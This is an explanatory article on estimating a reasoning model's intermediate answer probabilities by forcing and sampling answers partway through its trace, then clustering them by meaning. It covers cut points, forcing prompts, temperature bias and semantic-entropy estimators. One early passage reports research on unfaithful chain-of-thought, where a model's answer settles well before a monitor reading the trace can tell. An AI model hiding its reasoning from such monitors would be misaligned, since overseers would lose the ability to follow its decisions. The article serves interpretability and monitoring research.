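# Estimating a language model's intermediate credences by sampling forced answers and grouping them by meaning

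## What does the method estimate?

Forced-answer sampling estimates how strongly a language model favours different answers partway through its written reasoning. A researcher stops the model at a chosen point, adds a few words that make it answer at once, and repeats this many times from the same point. The researcher then counts different wordings of the same answer together and uses each answer's share of the sample as the estimate.

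### Sampling and reasoning traces

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, software picks one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question, and how often it gives an answer indicates that answer's probability. If an answer has a probability of 0.6, about 60 runs in 100 will produce it.

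Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. This written work is the model's reasoning trace. Traces can be long. In *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), the responses to ten hard mathematics problems averaged 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens.

Over that distance the likely answer can change several times or settle almost at once, and the final answer alone does not show which happened. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote 760 more tokens on average after its forced answer had changed for the last time. Software that could detect this point could save computation by stopping the model there. Knowing when the answer settles also matters for safety, because people who monitor a model by reading its trace rely on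 the trace to show where the model is heading, and it does not always do so. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on questions that mainly test recall, forcing an answer near the start of the trace usually produced the eventual answer, well before a second model that read only the text could identify it.

### Early answering

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the basic technique, which they called early answering, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning leads to its answer or follows a conclusion that is already fixed. They had a 175-billion-parameter model answer questions from eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 pieces of reasoning for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. For each piece, they asked the model for its single most likely answer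 with no reasoning, then again after each sentence, and checked whether each answer matched the one it gave after the complete reasoning.

On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time, which suggests that the model hardly needed the reasoning there. But changing the answer did not necessarily improve it. On LogiQA, a logic test, early answers differed from the final one more than on any other test except AQuA, yet reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

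Lanham and colleagues could read the model's probability for each letter directly because every question came with lettered options. Without options, a model may write the same answer as "Melbourne", "Melbourne, Victoria" or "the city of Melbourne", and no single number in its output gives the probability of that answer across all its wordings. We can estimate this probability by sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning.

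### Cut, force, sample, group

For open-ended questions the procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the trace at a chosen position, and keep only the text before it.
2. Force an answer by adding a forcing prompt, which is text such as "the final answer is" that makes the model answer at once.
3. Sample many forced answers from exactly this text, with fresh random choices each time and no further reasoning intended.
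4. Group the forced answers by meaning, and count how many fall into each group, or cluster.

Studies carry out these steps differently. Datta and colleagues cut the reasoning after every sentence, as did Bogdan and colleagues, who drew 100 forced answers at each cut. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) drew only four per position and used them to train a small network that predicts whether the model would answer correctly. Their forcing prompt adds the marker that ends the model's reasoning, then the start of a sentence stating the final answer, which the model completes.

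Grouping leaves the most room for judgement. The simplest tool is normalisation, which uses fixed rules to rewrite answers into a standard form, for instance by converting capitals to lower case and removing full stops, so that equal answers match exactly. Where such rules are not enough, a researcher can use an equivalence judge, which is any model that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. One common test is bidirectional entailment, under which two answers are equivalent if each implies the other, given the question. The question matters because, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty*, the word "Paris" alone does not imply that Paris is the capital of France, but it does as a reply to a question about France's capital. Grouping errors can be splits, which spread one meaning over several clusters, or merges, which put several meanings into one cluster.

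### An invented example

Suppose a model is asked which city was Australia's seat of government from 1901 to 1927. The correct answer is Melbourne, because Parliament moved to Canberra only in 1927. The model begins its trace: "Australia became a federation in 1901. Its capital is Canberra, but I should check when the government moved there." A researcher cuts the trace there, adds "The final answer is", and samples twenty forced answers. The model's text and the sample counts in this example are made up.

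| Meaning | Raw strings, with the number of times each came up | Count | Estimated credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" (7), "Melbourne, Victoria" (2), "the city of Melbourne" (1), "MELBOURNE" (1), "Melbourne, not Canberra" (1) | 12 | 0.60 |
| Canberra | "Canberra" (4), "Canberra, ACT" (1), "Canberra, the national capital" (1) | 6 | 0.30 |
| Sydney | "Sydney" (1), "Sydney, New South Wales" (1) | 2 | 0.10 |

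The twenty answers contain ten different strings, and the most frequent, the plain "Melbourne", has a share of only 0.35. Counting strings would therefore make the model seem far less certain than it is. If the two "Melbourne, Victoria" answers were mistakenly put in a cluster of their own, that single split would lower the estimate for Melbourne from 0.60 to 0.50.

### The target and its estimate

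The counts in the table are a sample, and another twenty draws would give somewhat different ones. Behind them lies a fixed quantity. Write x for the question, r for the trace up to position i, f for the forcing prompt and c for a meaning. The credence of c at that position is

credence(c) = Σ p(s | x, r, f), summed over all strings s that mean c.

Here p(s | x, r, f) is the probability that the model writes exactly the string s after the question x, the partial trace r and the forcing prompt f. It equals the product of the probabilities of the tokens in s, each computed from all the text before it. The credences of all the meanings at one position make up the forced-answer distribution. They add up to 1 if each string belongs to exactly one meaning and strings that give no usable answer also have a cluster.

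The idea of summing over strings comes from Kuhn and colleagues, who applied it to ordinary answers, without a cut trace or a forcing prompt. In their illustration, a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The first two answers mean the same thing, so Paris has a total probability of 0.9.

The definition includes both the forcing prompt and the partial trace. A different prompt therefore defines a different target, even if the two prompts look interchangeable to a human reader. If the model started again on the same question, it would probably write a different trace, and its credences after the second sentence could be quite different.

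Nobody can compute the sum in full, since the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. The usual substitute is the plug-in estimate, which treats the observed shares as if they were the true probabilities. With n forced answers, of which n(c) fall into cluster c,

estimated credence(c) = n(c) / n.

For Melbourne this is 12/20, or 0.60. A meaning that never came up gets an estimate of zero, whatever its true probability. If the true credence in Adelaide were 0.02, twenty draws would miss it about two times in three. The missing mass is the total probability of the meanings that did not appear in the sample.

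### Entropy

It is often convenient to describe the whole distribution by one number. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

H = −Σ credence(c) × ln credence(c), summed over all meanings c.

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability. With three possible answers, it reaches its maximum of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, when all three are equally likely. In the Australian example, Melbourne contributes 0.31, Canberra 0.36 and Sydney 0.23, for a total of 0.90 nats. The entropy of the ten raw strings would be 1.97 nats, and more than half of that would come only from variation in wording.

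Entropy over meanings is called semantic entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses it to detect answers that are both arbitrary and wrong. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) uses the term discrete semantic entropy for the version that can be computed from counts alone, which is the formula above with the plug-in estimates in place of the true credences.

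Entropy does not show which answer is ahead. If Canberra had received twelve of the twenty answers and Melbourne six, the entropy would still be 0.90 nats, but the model would be favouring the wrong city. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, make this objection to studies that follow only entropy along a trace. They show a case in which the answer 12 leads at first and then loses its probability to the answer 18. Neither the entropy nor the final answer would reveal this reversal. It is therefore better to keep the credence for each answer at each position and treat entropy as a summary.

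### Forced answers and free continuations

There is another distribution that one might want to know at the same position. Instead of forcing an answer, a researcher can let the model reason on freely to the end, many times over, and count the final answers. The probabilities of these answers form the continuation distribution. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues define it as a sum over everything the model might still write. With t for one possible continuation of the trace,

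continuation probability(c) = Σ p(t | x, r) × p(c | x, r, t), summed over all continuations t.

This formula does not include the forcing prompt f. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had already estimated a distribution of this kind at every token of a response by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On one question, the correct answer (the actress Robin Tunney) was the most probable until a single token early in the response, after which nearly all the probability moved to another actress, Mia Sara.

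The model gives a forced answer before it has finished reasoning, so later steps cannot affect the answer, even ones the model would almost always take, such as recalling that Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927. The wording of the forcing prompt, which the model did not generate, may also bias the answer.

The right distribution depends on the purpose. Wang and colleagues chose forced answers to measure the model's credences at the cut, before further reasoning could change them. Someone who wants to predict the final answer needs the continuation distribution, and can use forced answers only to the extent that their distribution matches it.

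Bigelow and colleagues interpret the probabilities they estimate as the model's degree of belief. They distinguish this from calibration, which concerns how often a model is right when it is confident to a given degree. Here, "credence" means only the probability that the estimate assigns to one answer at one position, whether or not either distribution describes a belief. A credence of 0.60 for Melbourne also doesn't imply that the model gets 60% of such questions right.

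## How are forced answers drawn, and how do the settings change the result?

To draw forced answers, a researcher must choose where to cut the trace, what text to add, where each answer ends and how the software picks tokens. All four choices affect the estimated credences. The last needs particular care because the usual settings distort how often each answer appears.

### Where to cut

The simplest choice is to cut the trace after every sentence. Datta and colleagues did this and also forced an answer before the first sentence, as a baseline without any reasoning. Boppana and colleagues cut at paragraph breaks, which gives fewer positions. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe et al., 2025) cuts each trace at four points a quarter of its length apart. Fixed fractions make it easy to compare short and long traces, but a cut can fall in the middle of a step. *SABER* (Cheng,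 Xiang et al., 2026) cuts wherever the model wrote "Wait", a word that often appears when a reasoning model goes back over earlier steps.

A cut just after a sentence that states an answer can be misleading, because the model might simply repeat that answer. If the invented trace about Australia stopped at "Its capital is Canberra", the model might answer "Canberra" only because it was the last city mentioned. The words that follow, "but I should check", make this less likely. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tests this effect with correct worked solutions to mathematics problems that end in a wrong stated answer, and finds that models often repeat the wrong answer. When a credence jumps right after a stated answer, the next few positions show whether the jump lasts.

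### What to add

A reasoning model writes a special marker when it finishes reasoning, and whatever follows is its answer to the user. A researcher can insert this marker at the cut or leave the reasoning open. Datta and colleagues inserted it and then added the beginning of an answer. Cheng and colleagues left the reasoning open and added "Wait, let me summarize. The answer is", followed by the opening of an answer box, a typesetting command that many models put around their final answers in mathematics. Because the prompt ends after the command's opening bracket, the model should write the answer next.

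A forcing prompt disturbs the model less if it matches what the model would have written anyway. Datta and colleagues specified a fixed reply format in the question and used the first part of that format as the forcing prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt was a data field named "answer", so that the next token should be a letter. For numerical questions, it was an open answer box. For a task in which the model had to write a search query, it was the start of a call to the search tool.

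### Where the answer ends

The software should stop each draw as soon as the answer is complete, for instance at the bracket that closes the box. A cap on the number of tokens ends draws that never complete an answer. Cheng and colleagues allowed 10 tokens. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, allowed 2 tokens for a multiple-choice letter, 30 for a mathematics test whose answers include long formulas, and 20 for everything else.

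A tight cap on answer length lowers the estimated credence of longer answers. With a cap of two tokens, "the city of Melbourne" would be cut off after "the city" and match nothing, while "Canberra" would probably fit. Counting the draws that hit the cap shows whether this is a problem.

The researcher then needs a rule for picking the answer out of the text, and the choice of rule can greatly change the result. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a comparison of prompting techniques, one technique had the model solve three practice problems before the real question and give all four answers in the same format. Measured accuracy fell from 52.96% to 22.50% when the software read the first answer instead of the last. With forced answers, however, reading the first answer after the forcing prompt is usually safer, because any later answer may come from further reasoning.

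Some draws contain no answer, as the model may write that it does not know or write nothing at all. Dropping these draws raises the credence of every other answer. If 10 of 20 draws named Melbourne and 4 were refusals, dropping the refusals would raise Melbourne's credence from 0.50 to about 0.63. Keeping these draws in two separate clusters is better. One cluster holds replies such as "I don't know", which have a meaning, and the other holds empty or broken outputs, which often indicate a fault in the prompt or the length cap.

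A study that scores only a fixed list of options cannot detect refusals. Boppana and colleagues, for example, converted the model's scores for the letters A to D into four probabilities that add up to 1. This method assigns a full set of credences even to a model that would otherwise have declined to answer.

### Published set-ups

| Study | Forcing prompt | Positions | Draws per position | Temperature |
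|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues | "Therefore, the final answer is", then an open answer box | After every sentence | 100 | 0.6, with top-p 0.95 |
| Feng and colleagues | "I have thought long enough. Now let me conclude: the final answer is" | Four per trace | 8 | 0.6, with top-p 0.9, for continuing cut traces; no separate value for forced answers |
| Datta and colleagues | End-of-reasoning marker, then the start of an answer in the task's format | Before the first sentence and after every sentence | 1 | 0.6 for search queries; the most probable token for letters and numbers |
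| Cheng and colleagues | "Wait, let me summarize. The answer is", then an open answer box | At every "Wait" | 4 | 0.6, with top-p 0.95 |

The number of draws varies from 1 to 100, depending on whether the study needed a full distribution or only the leading answer. The temperature hardly varies. Datta and colleagues chose 0.6 because it was recommended for generating text with their models, but that doesn't necessarily make it a good setting for measuring probabilities.

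### Temperature and top-p

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_T(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ p(b)^(1/T), summed over all possible tokens b.

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Temperatures below 1 shift probability from less probable tokens to more probable ones, and at 0 the software always picks the most probable token.

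Top-p sampling then keeps the most likely tokens, taking only as many as it needs for their total probability to reach p. It drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities again.

In the Australian example, suppose that each answer is a single token and that the true credences are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A temperature of 0.6 raises each credence to the power 1/0.6, or 1.67, giving 0.427, 0.134 and 0.022. Dividing these by their sum, 0.583, gives probabilities of 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04. The probabilities of Melbourne and Canberra now add up to 0.96, which exceeds the top-p threshold of 0.95, so top-p removes Sydney and divides its probability between the other two.

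| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Sydney | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The entropy falls by almost 40%, although the model is the same. More draws do not help, since they only make the estimate of 0.76 more precise. The two settings also reinforce each other. At a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.95 would have kept Sydney, because Melbourne and Canberra together have a probability of only 0.90.

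Sampling from the model's own distribution therefore requires a temperature of 1, a top-p of 1, and no similar filters, such as top-k, which keeps only a fixed number of tokens. Each string then comes up with exactly the probability that the definition of credence gives it. Software often loads a model's recommended settings by default, so it helps to set these values explicitly. The trace can still come from the recommended settings, because a credence describes what the model would answer after a given trace, however that trace was produced.

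A temperature of 0.6 makes sense for predicting the forced answers of a product that runs at 0.6. The resulting credences describe the model and its settings together, so neither they nor their entropies are comparable with those from a study that sampled at 1. Feng and colleagues calculated entropy from their eight forced answers. If they also used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 for these, their values are probably lower than the entropy of the models' own distributions.

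### Answers of several tokens

With single-token answers and no top-p, we could undo the effect of temperature by raising the shares to the power 0.6 and rescaling. This does not work for longer answers.

Temperature acts on tokens, not meanings, so a temperature below 1 penalises an answer whose probability is split across many wordings. Suppose Melbourne's 0.60 is split equally among six wordings, each starting with a different token that has a probability of 0.10, and the rest of each wording follows with certainty. Canberra and Sydney have one wording each, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10. At a temperature of 0.6, Melbourne falls to 0.45 and Canberra rises to 0.47, so the wrong city becomes the most probable answer. In the single-token case, the same temperature raised Melbourne to 0.73.

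The software also rescales the probabilities of the possible next tokens at every step. The total it divides by depends on the words already written, so it is different after "the city of" than after "Melbourne,". No single formula can therefore convert the shares of whole answers back into the model's own probabilities. Sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids this problem.

### Models that go on reasoning

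Even with the right settings, a model may not answer at once. Koh and colleagues tested four open models from 2025 on five sets of mathematics and science questions, and measured how often the models kept reasoning after one of two existing methods had ended their reasoning. DEER forces a trial answer whenever the model writes "Wait" and ends the reasoning if the model gives that answer a high enough probability. DynaSoR forces a trial answer every 256 tokens and ends the reasoning when three in a row agree.

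Koh and colleagues inserted the end-of-reasoning marker at the chosen point, without any forcing prompt after it. They let the model write its answer, choosing the most probable token at each step. If the model produced a second end-of-reasoning marker, they counted this as continued reasoning. The table gives the average rates over the five question sets.

| Model | Stopped by DEER | Stopped by DynaSoR |
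|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

These rates include questions where the model finished reasoning by itself and never wrote a second marker. Among questions where a method stopped the model early, the rates reach 43.3% for R1-Distill-14B with DynaSoR and 45.6% for QwQ-32B with DEER. Model size alone cannot explain the differences, since the rates for the two 14-billion-parameter models differ by a factor of at least ten.

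The rate rose with the share of the reasoning that the early stop removed. For R1-Distill-14B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the rate was low when DEER removed less than a fifth of the trace and about 40% when it removed more than nine tenths. The continued reasoning also tended to be longer when more had been removed (a correlation of 0.67), as if the model were making up for the missing part.

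Forced-answer studies are especially prone to this because they cut the trace at many early points, leaving out most of the reasoning. They also cut it where the model is undecided, which both stopping methods try to avoid. When DEER stopped QwQ-32B on MATH after a wrong trial answer, the model kept reasoning 76.6% of the time.

However, these rates do not carry over directly to set-ups with a forcing prompt. Koh and colleagues also tested several prompts on R1-Distill-14B, using the traces that DEER had stopped. With an open answer box after the marker, the rate of continued reasoning fell from 16.3% to 1.6%, and the average answer length fell from 1,252 tokens to 136. The average was at most 55 tokens on four of the five question sets, but 603 on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. A sentence before the marker announcing the final answer cut the rate to 0.1%, but answers still averaged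 444 tokens. When the only change was to prevent the model from writing a second marker, answers grew to 2,189 tokens and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 69.4%.

An open box works well because the model has to fill it before writing anything else. If the model then goes back to reasoning, the researcher can end the draw at the closing bracket. A prompt that ends in "the final answer is" leaves more room to avoid answering, since the model can continue with "not clear yet, so let me check". But the box only suits tasks with a matching answer format, and it makes it harder for the model to decline.

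### Keeping or discarding these draws

Draws in which the model continues reasoning before it answers can bias the estimate whether the researcher keeps or discards them. Suppose 60 of 100 draws in the Australian example give an immediate answer, with 30 for Melbourne, 24 for Canberra and 6 for Sydney. In the other 40, the model reasons further, usually retrieves the date Parliament moved, and answers Melbourne 38 times and Canberra twice.

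If the researcher keeps all 100 draws and uses the last answer in each, Melbourne gets 0.68, but this figure mixes the forced-answer distribution with the continuation distribution. If the researcher discards the 40 draws without an immediate answer, Melbourne gets 0.50, which describes only the remaining draws. If those 40 form their own cluster, Melbourne gets 0.30 and "no immediate answer" gets 0.40.

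Continued reasoning appears to change the answers. In the experiment by Koh and colleagues, R1-Distill-14B went on reasoning on 99 of the MATH questions and got 91.9% of them right. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal computation so that the inserted marker had more influence on the text that followed. With this adjustment, the model went on reasoning on only about a fifth of the 99 questions, and its accuracy on all 99 fell to 79.8%. Accuracy rose slightly on the other 401 questions, so the adjustment does not seem to have damaged the model in general.

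When the model continues reasoning before it gives a forced answer, keeping that draw makes the credences too similar to those the model would reach by itself. Because this happens most often after early cuts, the error is largest at the start of the trace, where it can make the model seem to have settled on its answer earlier than it did. Discarding these draws can push the credences either way, depending on which answers the model gives when it answers immediately. Putting them in a separate cluster shows how common they are. If that cluster's share is large, a better forcing prompt will help more than any correction afterwards.

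### The wording of the forcing prompt

Two prompts that both force an immediate answer may draw different answers. Cheng and colleagues compared their neutral prompt with one that read "Wait, I think my previous reasoning was incorrect. After correcting it, the answer is", again followed by an open box. They drew one answer with each prompt at every step of traces on olympiad problems. The two answers agreed more often as the reasoning went on in traces that ended in a correct solution, but continued to disagree even at late steps in traces that ended in a wrong one.

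This suggests that wording matters most when the model has not found a solid solution, but it does not show how large the effect is. The second prompt contains the claim that the reasoning is wrong, so it is a much stronger influence than ordinary rephrasing. With only one answer per prompt, the effect of wording also cannot be separated from chance. If the credences were 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, two answers drawn with the same prompt would differ 54% of the time.

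Ordinary rewording seems to affect accuracy less. The prompts that Koh and colleagues tried on R1-Distill-14B gave average accuracies between 73.6% and 74.6%, against 73.3% for the marker alone. But DEER had stopped these traces where the model was already confident, so wording could do little to change the leading answer. Credences can also shift a lot while accuracy stays about the same.

Smaller models may be more sensitive to the forcing prompt. Boppana and colleagues compared forced answers with probes, which are small networks trained to predict the final answer from a model's internal activity. Relative to the probes, forced answers did worse in smaller models than in larger ones. They suggest this may be because the forcing prompt is text the model would not have written, although they did not test other wordings.

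To check whether the prompt's wording changes the result, one can draw answers with two or three neutral prompts at a sample of positions, all at a temperature of 1. Differences between prompts are evidence of an effect only if they are larger than the differences between two batches drawn with the same prompt.

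## Why not read the credences from the model's token probabilities?

Sampling is often unnecessary for questions with lettered options. One forward pass (one run of the network over the text up to the end of the forcing prompt) gives the credence of every option with no sampling error, even for options too improbable to appear in most samples.

### Reading the options

In *STEP*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used this method to predict whether a model's answer is correct. They had two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, answer multiple-choice questions step by step. They cut the text after each step, added "Final Answer:" and converted the model's scores for the option letters into probabilities that add up to 1.

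They then compared two summaries of these probabilities: the share of steps at which the eventual answer had the highest probability, and that answer's average probability over all steps. The average usually separated correct answers from wrong ones better. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's average was higher for a random correct answer than for a random wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 65% for the share of steps. How strongly a model favours an answer is therefore informative, and recording only the leading answer would lose that information.

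In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning traces of five open reasoning models at every tenth of their length and read the probabilities of the answer letters at each point. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, the most probable letter was correct for 31–42% of questions with no reasoning, depending on the model, and for 49–73% with the full trace.

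The researchers checked whether this gain came from the trace's content or just its length or style. Across GPQA Diamond and a larger test, MMLU-Pro, the real traces raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points. Random tokens of the same length, or a trace from another question, never added more than about 4 points, and the real trace with its tokens shuffled added at most 11. So the trace affects the letter probabilities mainly through its content about the question.

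### Probability outside the options

Yu and colleagues rescaled the letter probabilities to sum to 1, as Boppana and colleagues did. Ballon and colleagues kept the original values and reported how much probability fell on other tokens. If A has a probability of 0.03 and B has 0.01, rescaling gives A a credence of 0.75, although the model had only a 0.04 probability of writing either letter.

Qwen3-8B had a similar problem. In 27% of its traces, the model wrote an answer box, which pushed the letter reading towards "A". Between the cut at nine tenths of the trace and the full trace, accuracy fell and the probability on tokens other than the answer letters rose. The model was probably about to write another box instead of a bare letter. A forcing prompt that ends inside an open box might have avoided this.

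A common test for letter bias is to reorder the options. This is awkward partway through a trace, because the trace may already refer to the options by letter.

Yu and colleagues point out that direct reading also works without letters, for any fixed list of answers that start with different tokens. Melbourne, Canberra and Sydney probably qualify, but "1/2" and "1/3" do not. Even with the three cities, the first token can mislead. In the invented sample of twenty answers, twelve meant Melbourne, but one of these began with "the" and another was in capitals, so reading only the token "Melbourne" would give a probability of about 0.50 instead of 0.60.

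### Why open answers are harder

Credences are hard to read from token probabilities when answers are open-ended, because one meaning has many wordings, nobody has a complete list of the possible answers, and long answers have low probabilities.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described in *Surface Form Competition* how different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. One of their examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", and the others include "Puddle" and "Coffee cup". A language model may put much of its probability on "Bathtub", which is also a good answer but isn't on the list. This leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", which could then rank below "Puddle". In another example, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" first when the researchers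 replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.".

Their remedy was to divide each option's probability by its probability after a short generic prompt, which corrects for wordings that are rare in general. This raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a passage continues. The resulting ratio is not a credence, because it can exceed 1. "Bathtub" and "Whirlpool bath" can also both score highly, when we need their combined probability.

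*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a formula for the amount of competition:

competition = Σ [P(all wordings of option l) − P(listed wording of l)], summed over all options l.

The probability outside the listed strings also shows when competition between wordings cannot change the leading answer. Suppose the listed wordings of two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, which leaves 0.15 for all other strings. Even if all of that belonged to the weaker option, it would reach only 0.45. In general, the leader stays ahead if the probability outside the listed strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. The credences are less certain, since the leader's could be anything from 0.55 to 0.70.

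The third problem is that each additional token tends to lower a string's probability. A string of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only 0.12. A full sentence naming Melbourne can therefore be less probable than the single word "Canberra", even if the model's credence in Melbourne is much higher.

Many studies compensate by using the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is known as length normalisation. For the twenty tokens, this gives 0.9. But the results no longer behave like probabilities, because the values for incompatible answers can add up to more than 1. *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) lists such values for answers about when the Declaration of Independence was signed: 0.79 for the sentence with 4 July, 0.66 for the one with 2 August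 and 0.62 for the one with 2 July. These three values alone add up to 2.07. Farquhar and colleagues, who use length normalisation themselves, acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification.

### Three ways to weight a cluster

Sampling solves the first two problems, because the model itself supplies the answers and their wordings. Once we have grouped the answers, we can still use the token probabilities to weight the clusters. There are three obvious choices:

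- **Counts.** The weight of a cluster is the number of draws in it.
- **Distinct strings.** The weight is the sum of the probabilities of the different strings in the cluster, with each string included once.
- **Every draw.** The weight is the same sum, but a string that came up five times enters five times.

In each case, we divide by the total weight of all clusters to get credences.

Suppose meaning A has one wording with probability 0.5, and meaning B has five wordings with probability 0.1 each, so the credence in each meaning is 0.5. The table shows each method's average estimate for A when samples are drawn at temperature 1 without filters.

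| Weighting | 10 draws | 20 draws | Very many draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Distinct strings | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Every draw | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

At any sample size, the fraction of draws that fall in a cluster equals the cluster's probability on average, because each draw has exactly that probability of falling there. The fraction still varies from one set of draws to another, so ten draws might well give A 0.4 or 0.6.

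Counting each distinct string once, weighted by its probability, favours A in small samples. Ten draws almost always include A's only wording, but on average they include 3.3 of B's five. The missing wordings make B look less probable than it is, which brings back some of the competition between wordings that grouping was meant to remove. Once every wording has come up, both this error and the random variation disappear, because the weights are the exact probabilities.

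Weighting every draw gives an error that never disappears. A probable string comes up more often and also gets a larger weight each time, so its probability counts twice. In a large sample, a string with probability p makes up a share p of the draws, and each draw has a weight of p. The cluster weights are then proportional to the sum of p²:

- A: 0.5² = 0.25
- B: 5 × 0.1² = 0.05

A's estimated credence is 0.25/0.30, or 0.83. Squaring the probabilities of whole strings and rescaling them has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5 would if temperature acted on whole strings. It also lowers the entropy, here from 0.69 to 0.45 nats.

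Aichberger and colleagues compared counting samples with a method that amounts to using the probabilities of the distinct strings sampled. Their artificial example has two strings with one meaning, with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.10, and two with another, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.45. Over 200 simulated runs, the probability-based estimates were more biased than the counts in small samples, but their variance fell much faster as the samples grew. But four strings are an easy case, because a modest sample will contain them all. Sentence-length answers may have thousands of wordings, most of which will never be sampled.

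### What the published estimators do

Kuhn and colleagues define the probability of a meaning correctly, as a sum over all its strings, but they estimate the entropy in a way that does not match this definition. Their formula takes the negative logarithm of each cluster's probability and averages it over the clusters found:

H ≈ −(1/K) × Σ ln p(c), summed over the K clusters found.

This estimator is biased, although they call it unbiased. It includes each cluster once, so a rare meaning influences the average as much as a common one. It would be unbiased if each term came from a separate draw, because frequent meanings would then appear in the average more often. With the Australian credences of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the formula gives 1.34 nats, but the true entropy is 0.90 and the maximum for three answers is 1.10.

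Aichberger and colleagues inspected the code behind that paper and report that it adds up the probabilities of all the draws in a cluster, which is the every-draw weighting, without rescaling the totals. If five of ten draws were the single wording of meaning A, and that wording had probability 0.5, the code would give A a "probability" of 5 × 0.5, or 2.5.

Their explanation of the error is less convincing. They argue that Kuhn and colleagues cannot use the averaging formula because nobody can sample meanings directly, only strings. But drawing a string and noting its cluster does sample a meaning. The problems are that the meaning's probability is still unknown and that the formula then ignores how often each meaning came up.

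Farquhar and colleagues corrected the averaging in their later paper by rescaling the cluster weights to add up to 1 and multiplying each logarithm by its weight, as in the ordinary entropy formula. The weights still come from length-normalised string probabilities. The published equations do not make clear whether a repeated string is counted once or each time it is drawn. McCabe and colleagues write the same weights as a sum over the sampled responses, which, read literally, counts every draw.

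Farquhar and colleagues also propose the version based on counts, for models that do not reveal their token probabilities. They call it an approximation that treats every sampled answer as equally probable, and say it converges to their main estimator as the sample grows. This description makes counting sound cruder than it is. Probable answers come up more often, so the counts already reflect their probabilities, and weighting the answers again would be a mistake. The convergence claim holds if the main estimator uses the true cluster probabilities, but it fails for every-draw weights, as the 0.83 in the table shows, and in general for length-normalised weights.

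Their counts also reflect a filtered distribution, because they sampled at a temperature of 1 but with a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50.

### How much the weighting matters in practice

The difference can be much smaller than in the example with A and B. McCabe and colleagues compared counts with probability weights for five models on four sets of questions. They measured how much probability would have to move between meanings to turn one set of credences into the other, and the averages ranged from 0.1% to 5.3%. Probability weights helped mainly when a very rare meaning happened to come up too often in a small sample.

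These averages probably understate the difference on some questions. When all the answers to a question mean the same thing, every weighting gives that meaning a credence of 1. The difference is more likely to appear at positions where a model is undecided between a short answer with one wording and an answer with many wordings, and those are often the positions of interest.

Aichberger and colleagues report larger differences on a different task, using entropy to separate correct answers from wrong ones. They scored performance on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a 30-billion-parameter model, replacing the original estimator raised the score from 0.82 to 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 0.44 to 0.86 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. However, the replacement changed both the cluster weights and the entropy formula, and its weights came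 from distinct strings, so we can't tell from this comparison how counts would have done.

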